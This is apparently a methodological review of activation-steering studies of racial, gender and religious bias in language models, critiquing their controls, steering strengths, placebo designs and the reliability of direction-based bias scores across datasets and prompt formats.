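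The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The two decisions differed in 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated name, a split consistent with chance (p = 0.83). Approvals rose with the credit score, so the model did use the financial information.

Tripathy and Buckmann then computed the difference in means between the two groups' hidden states at the last token in every layer. The cosine between paired hidden states stayed close to 1 in all layers, as expected, because the prompts share nearly all their words and their hidden states therefore have a large component in common. The length of the difference in means grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

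They conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal and then suppresses it at the end as a kind of fail-safe, but their figures also allow a simpler explanation. The difference between paired hidden states was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks, so between those layers it grew only in proportion to the hidden states. The final drop may come from normalisation, because the Hugging Face library they used normally returns the last hidden state after the model has rescaled it. The cosine between the paired hidden states also dipped slightly in the last layer, so they probably moved further apart there relative to their size.

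### Flipping the decisions

For the steering test, they drew 100 pairs at random and added a multiple of the average difference μ to the hidden state at one layer:

h′ = h + αμ

A positive α pushes the hidden states towards the Black-associated names and a negative one pushes them towards the White-associated names. The experiments used strengths of up to 40 at every second layer.

Without intervention, Gemma approved 32 of the 100 applications with White-associated names. Moving the hidden states towards the Black-associated names with strength 40 at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of these approvals into denials. The same change had little effect in early or late layers. For denied applications with Black-associated names, moving the hidden states towards the White-associated names produced few approvals.

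The sample of 32 decisions is small, though this is not the main weakness. If all 32 flipped, the 95% confidence interval for the true flip rate would run from 89% to 100%. The interval is wider for intermediate rates, and 16 flips out of 32 would give a range of 32% to 68%. All the cases also use the same 15 names per group.

The size of the added vector is a bigger problem. Adding μ once has roughly the same effect as changing the name, which altered very few decisions in the original comparison. At a strength of 40, the added vector is 40μ, which is about 40% as large as the hidden state and far larger than the shift any real name produces.

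Suppose the model's score for "A" exceeds its score for "B" by a margin of 4 on an approved application, and each addition of μ lowers that margin by 0.1. Forty additions would bring the margin to zero. Changing the name once would lower it by 0.1, which would flip only applications already within 0.1 of the threshold. Steering can therefore have large effects while approval rates stay equal, even if no mechanism suppresses race. Tripathy and Buckmann also found no significant difference in the margins, which limits how large the effect of changing the name could be.

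Large pushes can also damage a model. *It's How You Ask* (2026) steered a model along the difference between prompts written in language associated with women and with men. Small pushes towards the women's side gave coherent answers with more hedging, while large ones made the text degenerate. The mortgage experiment would not reveal such a breakdown, because the model can only answer "A" or "B".

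Tripathy and Buckmann did find the breakdown in Llama-3.1-8B, which they tested as a replication. Steering did not reliably flip answers, and at the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" before the restriction fell below 0.5. They don't count this as evidence that Llama is robust, which seems right.

### Is the effect really one-way?

Tripathy and Buckmann read the difference between the two kinds of push as a directional bias that an audit of outputs would miss. But a flip depends on the distance to the threshold as well as on the push. In this invented example, μ lowers every margin by 3 and −μ raises every margin by 3, so the effect is perfectly symmetric:

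| Decision and name | Push towards | Margin before | Margin after | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, White-associated | Black-associated | 2 | −1 | Yes |
| Approved, Black-associated | White-associated | 2 | 5 | No |
| Denied, White-associated | Black-associated | −6 | −9 | No |
| Denied, Black-associated | White-associated | −6 | −3 | No |

Only one row flips, plausibly because Gemma's denials start further from the threshold than its approvals. Gemma denied nearly three quarters of the applications, including some with credit scores as low as 300. Reporting how far each push moved the margin, instead of how many decisions it flipped, would show whether the effect is one-way.

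If pushing approved applications towards the White-associated names (the second row) also led to denials, the model would be reacting to a large disturbance and not to race. The experiment includes this case, but the draft describes the applications as denied when it reports the result, so it is unclear what happened to the approved ones.

Qwen2.5-14B also treated the two groups alike in its decisions, but steering it produced the reverse of Gemma's pattern. Steering flipped decisions mainly for applications with Black-associated names, and it worked in later layers instead of the middle ones. Even if both effects are genuine, an auditor could not infer the direction of a hidden bias in one model from its direction in the other.

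### The placebo and the length of the vectors

As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors flipped far fewer approvals, but they were also much shorter, both in absolute terms and relative to the hidden states. The draft doesn't mention rescaling them to the same length. At the same strength α, the placebo therefore changed the hidden states less, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of direction from that of length.

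The placebo vector's short length is not very informative. If both names in a pair come at random from the same pool, each name appears about equally often on either side, so the average difference tends towards zero however the model represents the names. A better placebo would divide the names by something other than race, such as their number of tokens, keep each name on its side, and scale the resulting vector to the length of μ.

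The same problem affects another experiment, which took the difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped every approval at a strength of 10. Tripathy and Buckmann take this as evidence that the late difference carries a potent racial signal rather than noise. But that vector is much longer than the one from layer 24, so adding it at a strength of 10 may change the hidden state more than adding layer 24's own vector at a strength of 40. Rescaling both vectors to the same length would show whether the late direction is more effective.

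Length is a poor predictor of how well steering works. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and tested whether steering worked better when the difference between the positive and negative examples was larger. The size of the difference explained 0.2% of the variation in success (R² = 0.002, p = 0.76). So a racial difference of length 1,200 is not by itself evidence that race has much influence on the decision.

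### Random directions as a control

Huang and colleagues ran the control that the mortgage study lacks. They used their CogBias benchmark, which mostly covers cognitive biases, to study four families of bias in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Judgment biases include anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. Information-processing and response biases involve factors such as the order of the options. Only the social family, which uses BBQ questions, is about stereotypes.

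For the social family, they contrasted prompts stating that demographic information is often a useful cue with prompts stating that it does not reliably predict behaviour. Their directions are not group directions either. They scaled the difference in means to length 1 and subtracted 1.5 times the result from the hidden states. The strength of 1.5 is not comparable with the strength of 40 in the mortgage study, which did not rescale its vector.

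They then did the same with 100 random directions of equal length. The table shows how much the share of biased answers fell:

| Bias family | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.123 |
| Information processing | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Social | 0.118 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Response | 0.130 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 0.122 |

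The average reduction was 0.120 with the learned directions and 0.113 with the random ones. None of the eight differences was significant, and directions at a right angle to the learned ones gave the same result. Random directions did better in three of the eight comparisons, although Huang and colleagues write that the learned directions consistently did better. With 50 test questions per family, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for the learned directions, but most of the reduction did not depend on which direction was used.

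Directions learned for one family worked almost as well on the others, with an average reduction of 0.13 compared with 0.14 on their own family.

Steering probably lowers the bias score partly by disrupting the model. On the BBQ questions, an answer counts as biased if it picks a person when the text gives too little information, so anything that stops the model from naming someone lowers the score. In preliminary tests, accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 100% to 0% at strengths of 1.0 and above, and the comparison used 1.5. Huang and colleagues report that steering barely affected Llama's performance on 25 benchmarks, but they ran those at a strength of 0.1, which reduced Llama's bias by only 0.05 to 0.09.

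Random directions are not always this effective. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors, made by averaging over contrasting pairs, with three sets of controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The steering vectors moved the behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three sets of controls had effects near zero.

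The third control is the strictest, since it compares pushes that disrupt the model equally. A steering effect can be specific to its direction, but researchers have to show this in each case. Reversing the push is another easy test. Adding a genuine bias direction should make answers more biased and subtracting it should make them less biased, whereas a push that only damages the model would tend to lower the bias score whether it is added or subtracted.

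### What right angles mean for steering

The average cosine of 0.010 between the bias directions in Llama and Qwen is uninformative, because the two models' coordinates do not correspond. Huang and colleagues infer a shared functional organisation from the similar way bias fell in both models as steering strength increased, with a correlation of 0.62 between the two curves. But any two curves that fall with steering strength will correlate, and steering along random directions also lowered the scores.

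Within a single model, two perpendicular directions can have the same effect. Suppose the output rises by 1 for each unit moved along (1, 0) and does not change along (0, 1). Moving one unit along either (1, 1)/√2 or (1, −1)/√2 then raises the output by 0.71, although these two directions are perpendicular. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained a set of steering vectors to improve a model's answers to science questions, then trained further sets at right angles to the earlier ones. The later vectors still worked well on their own, with only a modest loss. A cosine of zero between two bias directions does not prove that they influence different behaviour.

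The effect of a small push along a direction depends on the angle between that direction and the gradient of the output. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this angle for social bias in Qwen2.5-7B. They compared a direction computed from stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers to BBQ questions with the gradient of the model's preference between the two kinds of answer, after removing the part of the gradient that affects the "unknown" option. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.016 and a range of −0.096 to 0.025 across the 11 question categories.

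Removing the bias direction still lowered the BBQ score on ambiguous questions in every category, because that score combines two things:

score = (share of questions answered) × (lean of those answers towards the stereotype)

A model that always chooses "unknown" scores zero, so pushing it to answer less often looks like a reduction in bias. Dividing the published scores by the answer rates separates the two factors:

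| Category | Score before and after | Share answered | Lean of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.979 → 0.652 | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.845 → 0.485 | 0.09 → 0.15 |

For age, the answers became less stereotyped, though about half of the drop in the stereotype score came from answering less often. For religion, the score hardly changed, but the answers became more stereotyped. On questions that contain enough information to answer, the score rose in both categories.

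The model also chose "unknown" when it should have answered. In a separate test of six categories, steering changed the model's answer to "unknown" on 20.8% of the answerable questions, and accuracy on those about religion fell from 0.484 to 0.084. Li and colleagues found that the bias direction was practically the same as a direction they had estimated for noncommittal answers, with a cosine of at least 0.997 between the two.

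Replacing the ordinary direction with one based on the preference gradient made the change in preference on new questions four times as large (0.016 instead of 0.004) and barely changed the share of "unknown" answers. In this case, the angle with the gradient did predict which direction would change the preference more. The same replacement gave worse results in Llama-3.2-3B, where the ordinary direction had already reduced stereotyped answers without making the model much less willing to answer.

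Li and colleagues also tested a random direction on the age questions, and it changed almost nothing. The apparent conflict with the CogBias result may come from how each intervention set the size of the push. Huang and colleagues subtracted a vector of fixed length, so random and learned pushes were equally large. Li and colleagues subtracted eight times the hidden state's own projection on the direction. That projection is usually small for a random direction, so the random push was probably much smaller, even though they had matched the lengths of the vectors beforehand.

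### Spillover to other kinds of bias

If the directions for gender, race and religion overlap, removing one should affect the others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, measured such side effects in ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of 160 experiments, they applied one of four methods to reduce a model's bias about gender, race, religion or profession, then scored the model on all four kinds of bias with StereoSet.

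The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6% of cases. Scores became significantly worse in 31.5% of the evaluations of untargeted categories. For example, targeting race lowered the average score for profession by 3.20 points out of 100.

These figures do not measure bias alone. The score, called ICAT, multiplies a model's coherence (the percentage of cases in which it prefers a meaningful continuation to an unrelated one) by a measure of balance:

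ICAT = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Here S is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. A model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If an intervention lowers S to 58 and coherence to 80, the score drops to 67.2, even though the model has become less biased. Chand and colleagues also plotted the changes in S separately, and in many runs a reduction in the targeted stereotypes did come with an increase in others. The religion results are especially noisy because that category has only 78 examples, so each one moves S by 1.3 points.

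Two of the four methods use a bias direction. One removes the hidden state's projection on that direction in the second-to-last layer, and it reduced the preference for targeted stereotypes in 35% of runs. The other does the same in the last five layers and succeeded in 42.5% of runs. Of the remaining methods, an instruction in the prompt succeeded in 45% of runs and an edit to the model's weights in 72.5%. The choice of direction may partly explain the lower success rates of the first two methods, because Chand and colleagues applied PCA to the differences within pairs, which can discard the difference in means.

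Chand and colleagues attribute the spillover to entangled representations, in which gender, race and the other categories occupy overlapping parts of the representation space. They do not report the angles between their four directions, so the study does not show whether those angles predicted which biases would worsen.

Overlap alone also would not obviously predict harm. If the gender and race directions have a cosine of 0.8, as Lu and Rimsky found in Llama 2 Chat, removing the gender component shortens a difference along the race direction to 60% of its length. With a cosine of 0.3, 95% of the length remains. In both cases the racial difference shrinks, which should reduce racial bias if the later layers respond to it in a simple way. An increase in racial bias would need another cause, such as general damage to the model or the loss of a component that offset a stereotype.

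The data for a direct test already exist. Each of the ten models has four directions, which form six pairs, so 60 cosines could be compared with the measured spillover from the two methods that use those directions.

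## Repeat measurements with other data, prompts and tasks

A researcher who computes a race direction might get a different result with different texts, a different prompt or a different decision task. Few studies of social bias have checked this, and those that have mostly compare steering effects, not bias scores. Some also report the cosine between two versions of the same direction, which is the most direct evidence of how much a direction depends on the data used to compute it.

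### Steering four kinds of decision

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) test whether a model's decisions depend on gender or race. They compute each direction v with the weighted mean difference from their earlier work. They then neutralise any explicit mention of gender or race in the prompt. At every token, they remove the hidden state's own component along v and add λv, with λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The bias score is the slope of the line that best fits the output against λ.

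This slope depends on the length of v, which Cyberey and colleagues set with a separate group of validation texts:

length of v = (range of projections) / (range of disparity scores)

If clearly female texts have a projection of 6 and a disparity score (female minus male probability) of 0.8, and clearly male texts have −6 and −0.8, the length is 12/1.6, or 7.5. Setting λ to 1 then moves the hidden state about as far from neutral as a text to which the model assigns one gender with a probability of 1. The shifts therefore stay close to the range of real texts, while those in the mortgage study reached 40 times the difference between the groups. Moving from the male end to the female end raises λ from −1 to 1, which changes the output by about twice the bias score.

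| Task | Input | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial | One sentence by the defendant, in African American Language or White Mainstream English | Convict or acquit; life sentence or death |
| Credit | Profile of a German loan applicant | "Good" or "Bad" risk |
| Admissions | First name, grades, clubs and recommendation letters | Admit or reject |
| Medical | Exam question about a patient | One of four answers |

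Cyberey and colleagues audited three general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They added Saul-7B, a legal model, for the judicial task, and specialised versions of Llama 3 for the credit and medical tasks. For comparison, they ran an ordinary output test, which changes the gender or race in the prompt and measures the difference in decisions.

On the admissions and medicine tasks, most differences were below one percentage point with either method, so steering does not produce a large bias score on every task. The methods disagreed more on the other two tasks. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, Llama rated women a bad risk 0.69 points less often than men, but its steering score was −5.11. Saul convicted speakers of African American Language 2.91 points more often than speakers of White Mainstream English, and its steering score was 19.66.

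### The test with names

If a steering score is far above the output difference, the output test may have missed a bias, or steering may exaggerate it. To find out, Cyberey and colleagues repeated the credit task with first names instead of a stated gender. They used US birth records to find the share of girls among children with each name. The names' projections on the gender direction correlated with this share at 0.70 to 0.82.

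The table shows the difference between women and men in the rate of "Bad" ratings, in percentage points. A negative value favours women.

| Model | Steering score | Gender stated | Names at least 90% one sex | Names almost entirely one sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −1.26 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −1.02 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −1.03 | −0.91 |
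| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | 1.10 | −0.44 | −1.84 |

The results for names support the direction of the steering scores. This matters most for Fin-Llama3, the finance model, where stating the applicant's gender had the opposite effect. The results support the size of the scores less strongly. Across the four models, the steering scores correlate at 0.80 with the results for the most gendered names, but at only 0.07 with the results for names that are at least 90% one sex. Four models are too few to establish either correlation.

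Llama's gap more than triples between the last two columns, which is also hard to explain because a name that is 95% female already makes the applicant's gender fairly clear. Names given to only one sex may differ from other names in frequency or in the ethnic groups that use them, and these differences may affect Llama's output.

Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering affects the rest of the decision. They calculated the share of the variation in ratings explained by each of the most important other variables, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07. Steering evidently leaves the financial reasoning mostly intact. However, the audit did not include steering along random directions of the same length, so it does not show how large a slope an arbitrary direction would produce.

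### Racial bias in convictions, measured twice

The original race direction came from texts in two dialects. Cyberey and colleagues computed a second direction from the RacialIdentity dataset, whose contributors wrote one text as themselves and another from the perspective of someone of a different race. They then used it to steer the judicial decisions again. A positive score means that steering towards the Black end raises the conviction rate. The last column gives the result of an output test that states the defendant's race.

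| Model | Cosine between the two directions | Score, dialect | Score, identity | Difference as share of larger score | Race stated in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 3.21 | 2.69 | 16% | −14.44 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 6.61 | 6.39 | 3% | −7.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 22% | −6.35 |
| Saul-7B | 0.58 | 19.66 | 4.62 | 77% | −14.70 |

Both datasets give similar scores for the three general-purpose models, which is good evidence of reliability for this task. Saul's score depends heavily on the dataset: it is by far the most biased model with the dialect direction but ranks below Ministral with the identity direction.

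Cyberey and colleagues conclude that the scores agree more closely when the directions have a higher cosine similarity. Their evidence comes mainly from Saul, whose two directions come from different layers and have different scales. But among the other three models, the scores agree most closely for Ministral, which has the lowest cosine.

The other tasks do not support the claim either:

| Task and concept | Model | Cosine | First score | Second score |
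|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Credit, gender | Fin-Llama3-8B | 0.96 | −3.66 | −2.15 |
| Credit, gender | Ministral-8B | 0.89 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Admissions, gender | Ministral-8B | 0.89 | 1.44 | 0.68 |
| Admissions, race | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| Admissions, race | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Admissions, race | Ministral-8B | 0.68 | −1.31 | −1.05 |

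Ministral's gender directions have a cosine of 0.89, yet one gives about twice the bias of the other in both tasks. Its race directions are further apart but agree better. Without Saul, the audit has 16 pairs of scores, and the rank correlation between the cosine and the relative difference is about zero. Some of these scores are so small that their relative difference means little, and most of the cosines appear in more than one pair. Even so, the data give no reason to expect closer scores from a cosine of 0.9 than from one of 0.7. (The paper gives Qwen's second credit score as −1.78 in one table and −1.30 in another, but the correlation is near zero with either.)

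The cosine between the directions is a poor guide to how much the bias scores differ, partly because the score is proportional to the length of v, which depends on the validation texts. If two datasets produced the same direction but lengths of 7.5 and 10, the second score would be a third larger than the first.

The score also depends on the angle between v and the gradient of the decision. Suppose the first direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the gradient. The second could then have any cosine in these ranges:

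| Cosine between the two directions | Possible cosine of the second with the gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.52 |
| 0.84 | −0.27 to 0.77 |
| 0.68 | −0.50 to 0.90 |
| 0.47 | −0.70 to 0.98 |

Random errors in thousands of dimensions would rarely come near these limits, because they would be almost perpendicular to the gradient. But datasets differ systematically, for example in dialect or politeness, and a judge's decision could well depend on those differences.

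The two directions gave bias scores with the same sign in 17 of 18 pairs. The exception was Llama's near-zero score for race in admissions. The output tests were less consistent. In the judicial task, implying race through dialect and stating it outright gave opposite signs in five of eight cases.

Two steering scores can agree without being valid. Both directions indicate that the models convict Black defendants more often, but all four models convict fewer defendants when the prompt describes them as Black instead of white. Cyberey and colleagues note that the models often associate a dialect sentence with a different group from the one in the dataset's label, which may explain why the output tests conflict. Alternatively, the models may have learned to be careful when race is explicit, as Sun and colleagues found in Llama 3. The steering scores would then describe behaviour in prompts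 where race is only implied. But three of the four models convict speakers of African American Language slightly less often, so this explanation doesn't fit well either.

### A race subspace that depends on the prompt format

The audit's admissions task comes from *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025). Nguyen and Tan had reached a less favourable conclusion about whether a representation of race carries over to new settings.

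Nguyen and Tan looked for a subspace containing many directions rather than a single direction. They ran Gemma 2B on two applicants and copied the part of the hidden state inside a candidate subspace from one run to the other. They adjusted the subspace to make the model's decision match the one it makes when the applicants' names are swapped in the prompt. The best subspace had 500 of the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions and reproduced that decision in up to 85% of test cases.

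To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's component in this subspace with the average over all applicants. They measured bias with a BiasScore, which ranges from 0 to 50. To compute it, they took the standard deviation of the decisions (0 or 1) for four otherwise identical applicants with Asian, Black, Latino and White names, averaged it over many profiles, and multiplied by 100. In admissions, replacing the component lowered the score from 13.54 to 5.75 and raised the acceptance rate by 5 percentage points.

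Nguyen and Tan next tested the subspace from admissions in three new settings. As a baseline, they removed a random 500-dimensional subspace. Changes in the acceptance rate are in percentage points.

| New setting | Original BiasScore | After race averaging | Change in acceptance | After random removal | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.25 | 3.95 | +5.69 |
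| Bulleted list instead of prose | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.19 | 6.52 | +23.00 |
| Race stated instead of implied | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.50 | 23.03 | −5.25 |

The transfer to hiring worked, but removing a random subspace worked nearly as well. Random removal is not an ideal baseline, because it deletes a component while the main method averages one. A random subspace of this size contains about a quarter of a vector's squared length, so deleting it changes the vector a lot. Averaging within random subspaces would be a fairer comparison.

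The method failed when the prompt gave the same facts about the applicant in a bulleted list instead of prose. The BiasScore fell only because the model rejected almost everyone. The acceptance rate dropped from 41% to under 4%, and a model that rejects all applicants scores zero. When race was stated, averaging the entire hidden state gave almost the same BiasScore (5.05) and changed the acceptance rate less, so the race subspace had no clear advantage.

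Transfer worked in the opposite direction. A subspace from the list format lowered the BiasScore on prose from 10.94 to 6.44 and raised acceptance by only 2 points. The angles between two subspaces don't depend on their order, so angles alone cannot explain why transfer works in only one direction. How the model uses the hidden state in each format must also matter.

Results were worse for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Averaging within its admissions subspace removed the bias in hiring by making the model accept every applicant.

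Cyberey and colleagues contrast their success across tasks with these results, but the two studies mostly tested different things. Cyberey and colleagues' audit uses one prompt template for each task, so it does not show whether its scores would hold if the prompt changed from prose to a list. It also counts a repeat as successful if two directions give similar slopes. Nguyen and Tan used a harder test, in which an intervention had to remove the bias without changing how many people the model accepts.

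Cyberey and colleagues derive one direction from texts about gender or race, independently of the decision prompt. Nguyen and Tan fit hundreds of dimensions to decisions in a single prompt format, so their subspace can capture features of that format much more easily. Nguyen and Tan also use smaller models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters compared with 7 to 8 billion. Testing both methods on the same model with several prompt formats would show which of these differences matters.

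The audit gives only limited evidence of reliability on admissions, the task that both studies share. Ministral's two scores for gender bias differ by a factor of two, and Qwen's two scores for racial bias differ by a factor of six. However, most of the biases on this task are small, so the method had little to measure.

### Bias vectors tuned on one benchmark

*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering vectors transfer between benchmarks. The researchers computed eight vectors for Mistral 7B, each from 300 pairs of BBQ prompts about one kind of bias. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but with different answers, one less stereotyped than the other. The researchers tuned the layer and strength on more BBQ questions, then tested the vectors on StereoSet and on CLEAR-Bias, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safety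 training.

On average, the vectors improved the score by 12.8 points on BBQ, 8.3 on CLEAR-Bias and 1 on StereoSet. Three kinds of bias appear in all three benchmarks:

| Change in score | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +14.0 | +15.7 | +4.3 |
| Race | +9.0 | +3.8 | +3.0 |
| Religion | +6.8 | +7.8 | −4.1 |

The gender vector transferred well to CLEAR-Bias. The religion vector improved both question-answering tests but lowered the StereoSet score from 87.6 to 83.5, where a researcher with only BBQ results would have expected an improvement.

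The tests also measure different things. BBQ and CLEAR-Bias score the model's answers, while the StereoSet score here is ICAT, which also falls when a model becomes less coherent.

In Siddique and colleagues' BBQ example, steering changes the model's answer from a man with a Chinese surname to the correct one, "Can't answer". Li and colleagues found that a BBQ bias direction in another model was almost identical to a direction for noncommittal answers. If the same is true here, part of the gain on BBQ comes from making the model more noncommittal, which cannot help on StereoSet, where "unknown" is not an option. The steering vectors also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, from 50.7% to 46.8%.

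### Directions for other behaviours

Research on behaviours other than social bias provides more systematic evidence on repeat measurements of directions. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or a fake earlier reply in which the model has already chosen one.

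For each cue, the direction is the average hidden state when the cue changes the model's answer minus the average when it does not, using only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue. A separate direction was computed on each of four question sets, which cover academic knowledge, common sense, logic and popular misconceptions. The directions from three sets were then averaged to test whether projections onto that average identified the changed answers in the fourth.

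The table compares the average cosine between directions from different question sets with the AUC on the set left out:

| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B, cosine | Llama-3.1-8B, AUC | Qwen2.5-7B, cosine | Qwen2.5-7B, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake earlier answer | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| User suggests an answer | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Misleading argument | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
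| Examples with wrong answers | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Examples with a chance pattern | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The average cosine between directions from different question sets is 0.47 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. These values are far higher than random directions would produce, but the choice of question set still changes the direction a great deal. In Llama, directions that agree better across question sets also predict better on a new one, with a correlation of 0.96 across the six cues. In Qwen the correlation is only 0.32, which is not significant, since six points require about 0.81. The misleading argument cue has the lowest cosine in Qwen, yet its direction predicts about as well as the others on new questions.

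Even small adjustments to the data can change a direction. Gupta and colleagues recalculated their directions after balancing how often each answer letter appeared. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.91 in Llama and Qwen but 0.72 in OLMo-2-7B, although detection hardly changed. In a pilot experiment that let the model reason before answering, the directions were much weaker and largely perpendicular to the originals, so bias measurements from one-word answers may not apply to a model that reasons at length.

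They also found that subtracting the direction for one cue could correct errors caused by another, even when the two directions had low cosine similarity. In Llama, directions for different cues had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07, but subtracting one cue's direction still corrected 21.9% of the errors caused by another. Subtracting the cue's own direction corrected 29.2%, and subtracting a random direction corrected 0.8%.

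Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports a similar result for prompts. For each of 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well overall. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt tended to be easy to steer with the others.

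Within a single dataset, each pair of contrasting texts gives its own difference vector. Braun also found that the more closely these vectors align with their average, the more reliably that average steers the model. Researchers can calculate this alignment before running any experiment, but it cannot reveal a flaw that all the pairs share.

The effect of a steering vector may depend mainly on the questions it is applied to. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered three models to mention a misleading cue in their written reasoning. Only the largest, Gemma-3-12B, responded reliably. The researchers computed vectors on three question sets and applied each vector to all three. When they applied a vector to a different set from the one it came from, its effect correlated strongly with the effect of that set's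 own vector (0.97), but only weakly with its effect on its original set (0.22).

Some of the 0.97 correlation is an artefact, because both effects share the same questions and the same unsteered answers. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.75, partly because each half has fewer questions. The pattern is still clear, and it suggests that a model that looks more biased in hiring than in lending may simply be easier to steer in hiring.

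In this study, too, vectors with similar effects could point in different directions. Nguyen and colleagues built vectors in four ways, two by averaging contrasting examples and two by adjusting the vector until the model produced a chosen text. All four had similar effects in Gemma-3-12B. In the setting where they compared angles, the averaged vectors were almost perpendicular to the adjusted ones, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04.

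Some low cosines in the study may result from the choice of layer. Vectors for different cues, each from its own layer, had cosines between −0.20 and 0.82 in Gemma-3-12B. Another set of vectors, all from layer 24, had an average cosine of 0.88. The team also built the two sets differently, so layer may not be the only cause. A fair test of whether two datasets give the same direction should use the same layer and method for both.

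### A bias score from a single dataset

These studies repeat a direction or its effect, but none repeats the bias score cos(d, r) itself. Some algebra shows how far the score could be off. Suppose the group direction from each dataset, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a component that all datasets share and one that is peculiar to that dataset. Suppose also that the peculiar components are perpendicular to the shared one, to each other and to the reference direction. If c is the cosine between the directions from two datasets, then

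cosine of one dataset's direction with the shared direction = √c

measured cos(d, r) = √c × (cosine of the shared direction with r)

The measured score is too close to zero. If the reference direction has the same problem, the score is also multiplied by that direction's √c. Noise weakens a correlation between two tests by the same formula.

Averaging the directions from m datasets reduces the error. The factor √c becomes

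√(mc / (1 + (m − 1)c))

| Cosine between datasets | Factor, 1 dataset | Factor, 2 datasets | Factor, 4 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Dependence on the dataset matters most when comparing models. Suppose the direction shared across datasets has a cosine of 0.30 with pleasantness in two models, but the group directions from different datasets have a cosine of 0.22 with each other in the first model and 0.84 in the second. Measured with a single dataset, the cosines with pleasantness would be about 0.14 and 0.27. The second model would look twice as biased only because its group direction depends less on the choice of texts.

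The correction works only if the peculiar components are unrelated to the reference direction. If a researcher takes the group texts and the pleasant texts from the same source, both directions may reflect that source's style, and the score can be too high instead of too low. Two datasets can also share a flaw. If the Black and white speakers differ in formality in both datasets, the two race directions will be very similar, but each will partly measure formality.

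Repeating the measurement with a second dataset shows how much the result depends on the data. A researcher can compute a group direction from each dataset at the same layer, d₁ and d₂, and report cos(d₁, d₂) alongside cos(d₁, r) and cos(d₂, r). If cos(d₁, r) and cos(d₂, r) differ by 0.2, a difference of 0.1 between models is not evidence that one is more biased. Changes of prompt format need the same check, since the race subspace found with prose profiles failed when the same facts were given as a list.
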